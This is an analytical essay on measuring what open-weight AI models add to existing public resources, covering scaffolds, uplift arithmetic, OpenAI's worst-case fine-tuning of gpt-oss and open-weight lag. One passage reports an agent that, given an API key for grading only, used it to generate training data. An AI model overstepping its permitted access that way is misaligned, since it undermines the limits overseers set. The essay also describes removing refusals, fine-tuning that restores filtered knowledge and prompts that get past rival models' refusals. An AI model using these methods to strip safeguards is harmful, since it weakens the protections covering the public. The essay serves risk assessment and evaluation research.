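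The 60% limit is a cut-off for near-solutions that works reasonably well for copied code. None of the medal-winning entries exceeded it. But the program compares short runs of code, so an agent that read a winner's explanation and wrote its own version would pass. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed strategies are difficult to detect.

A model may have read the competition data or the winning solutions during training, which no list of permitted downloads can prevent. The ban on writing down predictions addresses this problem. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset after seeing the first few. Chan and colleagues tested for an effect on scores by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the rewritten competitions, compared with 8.5% of the originals.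 This result is reassuring for GPT-4o, but models that memorise more might still benefit.

### Taking data out of the model itself

A developer concerned about material in a model's training data can remove it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text on biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data. One version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two words from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version used a small classifier to recheck some of those documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

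The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also prepared a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

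The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

This is an inability claim with a small stated budget. Thirty-four chip-hours would cost around $100 at the H100 prices used earlier, or somewhat more if H200s are more expensive. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the original training tokens. The result is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it gives no assurance about an attacker with $10,000, and it may not carry over to other models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that another team found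 one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suggest that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic.

The finding changes when the model can read the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions from summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when they had the summary. The two conditions used the same weights and differed only by a paragraph of text, which amounts to adding one document to F.

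A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with this by training the model further to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the summary. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A developer who reports that a filtered model lacks some knowledge is describing the model without access to outside documents. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a search engine, so a claim about such a model should include public documents in F. The result is not too alarming, because the researchers gave the model exactly the right passage, which a real user would have to find. Also, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person with a search tool can read the document without any model, so the model probably adds little in such cases.

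### Degrees of availability

Some resources are neither fully public nor fully private, and whether a claim should treat them as available depends on who is assumed to be using the model.

- **Open licence.** Anyone may download the resource and build on it. It belongs in F for every user, and the budget covers only the cost of adapting it.
- **Gated access.** The text that O'Brien and colleagues used for their fine-tuning attack is an example, because its owners share it only with people who register. It is free for a researcher whose application succeeds. Anyone else would have to assemble a substitute, and the claim should charge that labour to the budget. The attack therefore costs an outsider more than its 34 chip-hours.
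- **Paid interface.** A closed model that customers reach over the internet is available but not free, so each use comes out of the budget. Testers may also want to ban it. Rank and colleagues gave some agents a key to OpenAI's models for grading only. One agent noted the restriction after two and a half hours, failed repeatedly to train a good model, and at about the seventh hour used the key to write training data. Interfaces can also change overnight. After a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI put the previous version back, as Casper and colleagues recount, and any claim that relied on the updated version stopped being true for new users.
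- **Withdrawn but still copied.** OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a developer takes down an open-weight model, casual users may no longer find it, but determined ones will. An inability claim should keep it in F. It should also include the altered copies, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.
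- **Downloadable but too large.** Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. This is more than ten H100s can hold. When Chan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested it, they used a hosting service. For most people such a model is a paid interface in practice, and the claim should charge for it accordingly. It differs from a closed model in that any company with enough chips can offer it, so no single provider can take it away.

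A claim can cover all five cases by specifying the user. The resources available to a registered researcher with a rented chip differ from those available to anyone with a laptop, and either list is a reasonable choice.

### Tools: the software around the model

Testers often overlook the scaffold when they argue about models and datasets, although it can affect the result just as much. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three free scaffolds, and it won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% of the Kaggle competitions. The best scaffold, AIDE, searches through many candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model to improve until time runs out. Its makers designed it for Kaggle competitions, which again raises the question of whether a free resource is a ready-made solution. AIDE can't win a medal without a model, but it contains much of what a Kaggle expert knows about how to work.

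*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later projects that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent more structure. One sets out planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as explicit steps, and another lets the agent store and share the datasets it finds. These are legitimate improvements, but part of the higher score is due to the people who designed that structure.

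The clearest case is from September 2026, when ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs tests of general reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold (ARC Prize calls them harnesses) and 99.9% with another.

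The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game but carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the record when a game runs long.

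| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters. Astra scored 34 points more in OpenAI's scaffold with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The run in OpenAI's scaffold also cost less, because Astra did not have to work out the game again at every move.

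OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra have since confirmed the main point.

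A claim that Astra cannot score above 63% on these games would therefore be true with one scaffold on the list and badly wrong with the other. An inability claim should count both features as available to users, because OpenAI uses them in its own products and offers them to any developer who pays for access.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing models because it treats every company alike. It also argues that a truly general AI should manage without the extra features. It now publishes both results, with labels. The labels matter because much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison too. Within the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

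ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code. That is right for a comparison with people. For a capability claim, though, F should contain only what existed before the attempt began. The environment for running code was a free resource, but the maze programs were not, because Astra wrote them during the attempt.

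## Separating a model's contribution from what public resources already allow

Once an analyst has listed the free resources a model may use, they still have to work out how much of the result is due to the model. When a language model transcribes Welsh by running a transcription tool someone else built, the transcripts are good, but the language model has added almost nothing. To measure what it adds, the analyst has to estimate how well its users would do with the same resources but without the language model.

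### The matching rule

Suppose someone attempts a task within a budget B. As before, M is the model and F is the list of free resources. The person's chance of success takes one of four values:

- p(0), with neither M nor F
- p(F), with F alone
- p(M), with M alone
- p(M, F), with both

The free resources are already public and will stay public whatever happens to M, so the uplift from M is:

uplift = p(M, F) − p(F)

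This subtraction isolates M only if M is the only difference between the two terms, so any resource that is free in one term must also be free in the other. People break this rule in two ways, and a line of algebra gives the size of each error.

Some analysts count F only on the model's side. They compare a person who has the model and the internet with a person who has neither:

p(M, F) − p(0) = uplift + [p(F) − p(0)]

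The answer is too high by whatever F achieves without the model, so M gets the credit for the internet. Others count F only in the baseline, and compare a bare model with a well-equipped person:

p(M) − p(F) = uplift − [p(M, F) − p(M)]

As long as extra resources never lower the chance of success, testing a model without public resources against people who have them can only understate uplift. The estimate is too low by whatever those resources would add to the model. This happens when an offline model is tested against experts who may look things up. Under the same assumption, giving public resources only to the model can only exaggerate uplift, as in a demonstration where a model with a search engine outperforms novices working from memory.

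The budgets also have to match, because a person without M can spend the money M would have cost on something else, such as a freelance programmer's time. If M's fees took 40 of the 100 dollars in the Welsh task, the fair comparison would be with somebody who had no model and the full 100 dollars.

### Complements and substitutes

Two hypothetical cases show how much the errors matter. In both, a novice has a weekend to build a working phone app. In the first, F is a set of powerful but badly documented code libraries, and M can explain them. In the second, F is an open-weight chatbot that writes code nearly as well as M.

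| | Libraries (complements) | Chatbot (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither | 5% | 5% |
| Success with F alone | 10% | 35% |
| Success with M alone | 12% | 36% |
| Success with both | 40% | 38% |
| Matched uplift | 40 − 10 = 30 points | 38 − 35 = 3 points |
| F only in the baseline | 12 − 10 = 2 points | 36 − 35 = 1 point |
| F only on the model's side | 40 − 5 = 35 points | 38 − 5 = 33 points |
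| F on neither side | 12 − 5 = 7 points | 36 − 5 = 31 points |

M and the libraries are complements, because each is much more useful with the other. A novice who has either M or the chatbot gains little from adding the other, so those two are substitutes. The matched uplift is ten times as large with the libraries as with the chatbot.

Neither mismatched method distinguishes the two cases. Counting F only in the baseline gives an uplift of 2 points in one case and 1 point in the other, which suggests that M hardly matters in either. Counting F only on the model's side gives 35 and 33, which suggests that M is very important in both. An analyst who sees just one of these figures can't tell whether the true uplift is 30 points or 3.

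The last row follows the matching rule, since F is missing from both sides, but it ranks the cases in the wrong order, making M look most useful where people already have something just as good. Matching is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and F must also contain the resources those people can get.

The usual way to divide credit between M and F is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the gain from adding M before F and the gain from adding it after F. M gets 18.5 points in the first case and 17 in the second, so this method also fails to separate the two cases. It would be a fair way to share a prize, but F will be available whether or not a developer releases M, so only the gain from adding M to F matters for the release decision.

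One model can complement another. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can do harm with a combination of models even when each one is safe on its own.

### The swap test

An analyst rarely has all four probabilities, and p(F) is often the hardest to get, because somebody has to attempt the task without M. The swap test is an easier approximation. The tester replaces M with a simple script or a weaker model, keeps F, the budget and the scoring the same, and runs the task again. Any part of the result that remains is not due to M.

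On the Welsh task, a short script can replace the language model with no loss. In the invented cases, if the replacement did no better than F alone, 10 of the 40 points would remain with the libraries and 35 of the 38 with the chatbot.

Two results from the previous section can also serve as swap tests. A prompt with a few worked examples came within about two points of the score that Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent, reached with ten hours of training, so nearly all of that score can be reached without the agent. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra loses most of its score in ARC Prize's Standard harness when GPT-5.6 Sol replaces it, so that difference comes from the model.

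What the test measures depends on what replaces M. Replacing M with a script measures what M adds to tools that involve no further intelligence. Replacing it with the best public model measures what M adds to what people can already download, which is usually what matters when a developer is considering a release.

The test should also be fair to the replacement model. Some models do much worse in an unfamiliar scaffold, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did in PostTrainBench, so a replacement may fail in M's scaffold only because the scaffold doesn't suit it. If F contains a better scaffold for the replacement, the tester should use that one.

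A result that stays the same after the swap doesn't show that M lacks the ability either. In the chatbot case, M succeeds 36% of the time by itself and adds little only because another resource was already available.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

For risks, the same subtraction has to take account of attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure with six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security:

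1. **Identify the threat.** Name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that would be and what resources they have.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones.
4. **Give evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
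5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.** Defenders may adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

The first step fixes the user and the budget, the second corresponds to p(F), and the fourth corresponds to the subtraction. The third accounts for existing defences, which capability tests usually leave out. A model may write excellent phishing emails, but if the spam filter stops them as reliably as it stops human-written ones, the extra harm is small. A risk assessment should therefore count an attempt as a success only if it gets past the defences in place.

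Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that the four studies on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. They consider these studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but do not call them wrong.

The biological study, for example, reported that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the internet, so the study measured something like p(M) and left out p(F). They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack using these pathogens, in which case even a matched comparison of knowledge would provide little evidence about harm.

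Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases, the first of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. It should not be applied to the models of 2026 without new evidence.

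The second case was sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. This abuse is older than generative AI, and people had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 such images. Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk. People can adapt open models to depict a particular person, non-experts can use the adapted models, and many of them run on a phone or laptop. Real incidents had already caused clear harm.

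In the second case, measuring uplift per attempt also misses part of M's effect, because an easier tool attracts more people. Suppose 1,000 people would try a task with F alone and 35% would succeed. If M raises the success rate to 38% and the number of people trying to 1,200, successes rise from 350 to 456. Only 30 of the extra 106 come from the 3-point uplift among the original group. The other 76 come from the 200 newcomers, whom a test of success rates would not count.

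The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

Later work has filled some of the gap. Developers have begun to compare new open-weight models with their public rivals, and OpenAI did so in detail in 2025. But Casper and colleagues still list the counterfactual risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI has an interest in showing that releases add little, yet the framework doesn't claim that there is already evidence for this.

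### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, together with a smaller version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company asked before the release:

- Could attackers fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity? High is a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, it means giving novices meaningful counterfactual help in making known biological threats.
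- Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

The first question is about the model's total risk and the second is about its marginal risk. OpenAI answered no to both.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused dangerous requests. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. Testing these versions comes much closer to measuring what an attacker could do than testing the released model, which scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer.

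The hypothetical attacker has technical skill and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about 5.3 to 6.3 million dollars at the rental prices used earlier. An attacker near the top of the seven-figure range could rent that much computing, so the assumption that they cannot build such a model depends mostly on their lacking the necessary expertise.

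Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows where fine-tuned gpt-oss ranked on the biology tests.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
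| Finding errors in published protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Behind | Within noise of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Behind | Significantly ahead of all three |
| Four outside tests, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with browsing |

The one-point lead over o3 should be disregarded. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss rather than the slightly earlier one used in the study, o3 ranks first on that test too.

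The lead over the open rivals is clearest on unpublished protocols, but no model reached OpenAI's expert threshold of 36.4% on them. On published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On tacit knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

On professional-level hacking contests, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Web access added little, because the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found useful information by browsing in only 4%. The team had blocked sites that publish the solutions. More attempts would help more than web access did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional contests to 75%. An attacker searching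 public code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

The study compared gpt-oss only with o3 on cybersecurity, so it does not estimate what gpt-oss added beyond other open models in that field. The cybersecurity case for release therefore depends on the low scores.

### Which way the untrained rivals bias the result

The team gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for its rivals. Let g′ be the score of gpt-oss after this training, r the rival's score as tested, and r′ the score the rival would have reached with the same training and tools. The study reports g′ − r, but the matched comparison is:

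g′ − r′ = (g′ − r) − (r′ − r)

If training helps the rival, r′ − r is positive and the reported gap overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. This is the same mistake as counting F only on the model's side. The error is a safe one for OpenAI's purpose, because the team found little advance even with the comparison biased towards finding one.

The bias could be substantial. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to the removal of its refusals and its access to a browser. In OpenAI's own tests, the rival models had no browser, and the researchers used special prompts to get past those models' refusals, which may not work as well as removing them.

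The outside tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, come closest to a swap test. R1-0528 also had a browser in these tests, and replacing gpt-oss with it lowered the score by about 3 to 5 points. This gap includes the benefit of OpenAI's extra training, so the difference between the two underlying models was probably smaller. OpenAI notes some uncertainty about the browsing software used with R1-0528, which could have lowered its score.

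Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss as released with other open models, without further training or browsing for any of them. On most of the biology tests, at least one other model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

It is fair to give the baseline the benefit of expert fine-tuning even when the worry is about novices, because novices can download a version that a professional team has already altered, as Tse and colleagues observe. Altered copies of a rival therefore belong in F for novices too. Novices could also download altered copies of gpt-oss after its release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover that possibility.

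Some features of the study point the other way, and make gpt-oss look less of an addition than it may have been.

The first is the use of o3. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get out of the public version. This is a sensible way to measure dangerous capability, but it sets the baseline too high because the public could not use that version. An attacker using OpenAI's interface has to get around the safeguards and may lose the account. If the non-refusing o3 represents what people already had, then p(F) is too high and the estimated uplift from gpt-oss is too low.

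A model's contribution also depends on what it costs to run. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed gpt-oss-120b behind R1-0528 and a Qwen3 model on its general index, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. It also noted that gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than both and called it the most intelligent model that can run on a single H100. An attacker with a seven-figure budget can afford any of the three, but someone with one rented chip may be unable to run the larger two. In that case, gpt-oss-120b adds more than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues concede that they measured marginal risk only by test scores, and that ease of running or fine-tuning a model could also matter.

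The third is incomplete effort. The training sets were small and the scaffolds simple, so an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. This matters a lot for OpenAI's first question, since a higher g′ could cross the danger threshold. It matters less for the second, because better methods would probably raise r′ too.

On balance, the study gives fairly good support to the narrow conclusion that, for a well-funded attacker, gpt-oss added little in biology to the open models of August 2025. It is weaker evidence about people with little money. It also did not measure uplift in the strict sense, because the scores show what models can answer, not how often people succeed with their help. Wallace and colleagues, who published the study at a 2026 conference, concluded that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss was limited. That is a reasonable inference from the scores, but the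 tests did not measure harm.

### A release decision with a moving target

Critics can object that the answer to OpenAI's second question depended on when the company asked it. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528. It added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work, and reported that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the frontier in biology. SecureBio, which had finished before they came out, had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than an untuned R1-0528.

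With the same weights and the same tests, then, gpt-oss might have counted as a larger advance a little earlier. OpenAI's model had not become safer in the meantime. Two competitors had published theirs. Any developer can use this argument, and the next one can add gpt-oss to the list of models that already exist, so total risk can climb in small steps, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. (How quickly such comparisons go out of date is a subject in itself.)

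The first of two replies is that OpenAI was right to add the new models, because a changing baseline is inconvenient but better than one known to be false. OpenAI wanted to know what a release would add to what was already available at the time, and leaving out two models that anyone could download would have broken the matching rule.

The other reply is that the decision did not rest only on comparisons with rival models. OpenAI had also concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High after fine-tuning, a finding that did not depend on Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues also make the critics' point, advising developers to consider absolute risk as well so that a series of modest releases does not gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without anyone noticing.

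The second reply matters more, but it depends on the evidence that gpt-oss was below High, and outsiders have to take much of that evidence on trust. METR made 17 recommendations about the fine-tuning experiments, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, and METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

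METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the comparison with rival models, because all of them are public, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the threshold in the same way. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds or, as a compromise, show them to outside reviewers before running the evaluations that depend on them.

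## How claims weaken as public models improve

Developers kept publishing models after OpenAI finished its comparison, and each release added to F, the list of free resources. So claims about a model can become trivial or false even if its weights don't change.

### What a longer list does to each kind of claim

The list of free resources rarely gets shorter, because published weights stay in circulation. The best score people can get with the model under test on a given budget therefore tends to rise over time and rarely falls.

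A capability claim stays true as public models improve, but readers learn less and less from it. This happened with the Welsh task after people published Welsh transcription tools.

An inability claim is more fragile, because one new download can make it false, and it is unlikely to become true again. The download may even be enough on its own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published eight months after gpt-oss, scores 151.6. If an attacker could carry out some dangerous task with Kimi K2.6, the claim that nobody can do it with gpt-oss and everything public would be false, even though gpt-oss would contribute nothing. When an inability claim fails, testers should therefore run the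 swap test before attributing the failure to the model.

Uplift usually shrinks as F grows, but this offers little reassurance. For example, a developer might publish M in January, and a competitor might publish a model about as good in June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Success with public resources other than M | 10% | 38% |
| Success with M as well | 40% | 42% |
| Uplift from M | 30 points | 4 points |

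M's uplift has fallen by 26 points, yet people who use M succeed slightly more often than before, and people who don't use it succeed almost four times as often. If M had been a closed model with checks on its customers, the June release would have been by far the more dangerous event, because everyone those checks had kept out could now reach a 38% success rate. An analyst who looked only at M's uplift would wrongly conclude that the risk was going away.

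Uplift can also grow if the new public resource complements M, as a well-suited scaffold would. Tse and colleagues make the general point in their November 2026 open-weight framework that changes in the setting where people use a model can significantly alter its risk, even if its capabilities stay the same.

### How long a lead lasts

The developer of a closed model may want to know how soon the public will have something as good. A rough answer needs only the speed at which the best models improve and the open-weight lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and open models trail by four months, then:

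lead at release ≈ 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

time to close it ≈ 4.7 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4 months

The second line returns the same lag used in the first because it assumes that open models improve as fast as closed ones. If open models gained only 10 points a year, they would take 5.6 months to close the lead, and at 20 points a year they would take 2.8 months.

In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or roughly 13 points a year, which is close to the rate of 14. The four-month lag is Epoch's average for January to May 2026. But Epoch also measured the gap in points directly and got 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is well above the 4.7 points implied by a four-month lag at 14 points a year.

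Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines catching up. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. A model can meet this lenient standard while its central estimate is still several points lower. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months at 14 points a year is 7 points, at the edge of the measured range.

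An open model might therefore be as good after roughly four months, and probably is after six or seven. An inability claim about something dangerous should use the shorter figure, because waiting for proof that an open model has caught up would take too long. The longer figure should be used for claims that open models have caught up.

Even a good average is little help in judging a single release, because the gap moves in steps as companies publish models they have spent months training. On Epoch's scores, the gap was about 6 points in late January 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.5. It had grown to 9.5 by early March, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released stronger models. Kimi K2.6 brought it back to about 6 on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to nearly 8 three days later.

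The estimate also assumes that a new closed model lies on the trend, but some are well above it. If a model comes out seven months ahead of the trend and open models improve at their usual pace, its lead will last about seven months longer than normal. If the developers of open models work out how the jump was achieved, the lead could be much shorter.

Finally, points are an unreliable unit for a claim that has to last. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at around 7 points and compared it to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, those two models are only 2.7 points apart. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new benchmark results can change old scores. A lag in months is easier to compare across editions, as long as everyone counts the months the same way.

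### Measured lags

They do not. Several groups measured the lag in 2026, with different tests and different rules for counting.

The broadest tests are the general indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb, uses the index from the ranking company Artificial Analysis to find the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well as a given open one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own benchmarks on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated each model's ability from the combined results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.

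Cybersecurity has more specialised measurements. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task. It also ran them on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI also built a cyber version of its index, and its *Open-weight models* gives the result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as of 16 October.

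| Measurement | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, all subjects | July 2026 | about 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | about 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
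| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary partly because they count from different dates. AISI and CAISI count from the release of a closed model with similar results. For its general figure, Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one. On Epoch's scores, Kimi K2.6 is slightly ahead of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and behind Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. Its lag was more than eight months counting from GPT-5's release, but only five counting from the day before Gemini 3 Pro's.

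The length of the task matters too. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the main network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. An independent evaluation that Lawfare describes found a similar pattern in Kimi K2.5, which was competitive on structured cyber tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The pattern may extend beyond security, since Epoch AI reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly.

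Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on that unpublished test. Epoch thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. Another explanation, at least for the science questions, is that every strong model now scores close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap.

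The choice of closed models for comparison can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch's general index leaves out models without enough public results, and some companies don't release their strongest models. Open models may therefore lag further behind the best existing model than behind the models on sale.

An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, if the best closed models have just improved sharply. By CAISI's estimate, GLM-5.2's cyber skills were about four months behind. But on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared to 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months before GLM-5.2 came out. After such a jump, the measured lag grows by a month every month until an open model matches it. This could explain why Epoch's cyber figure for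 October is at the top of AISI's range for July, although the two methods differ too much to show that the gap widened.

AISI's comparison with its own earlier results is more reliable because it used similar tests. The open models of January to September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months, so the newer range of 4 to 7 months shows that the gap narrowed, at least up to the closed models of February 2026. A 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues still gives a lag of 6 to 12 months, taken from work from 2024 and 2025. A developer who relied on the upper end of that range would plan for two or three times as much warning as AISI or Epoch now measures.

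These lags all apply to people who can run a very large model or pay someone else to run it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a home graphics card took up to a year to catch up with the frontier.

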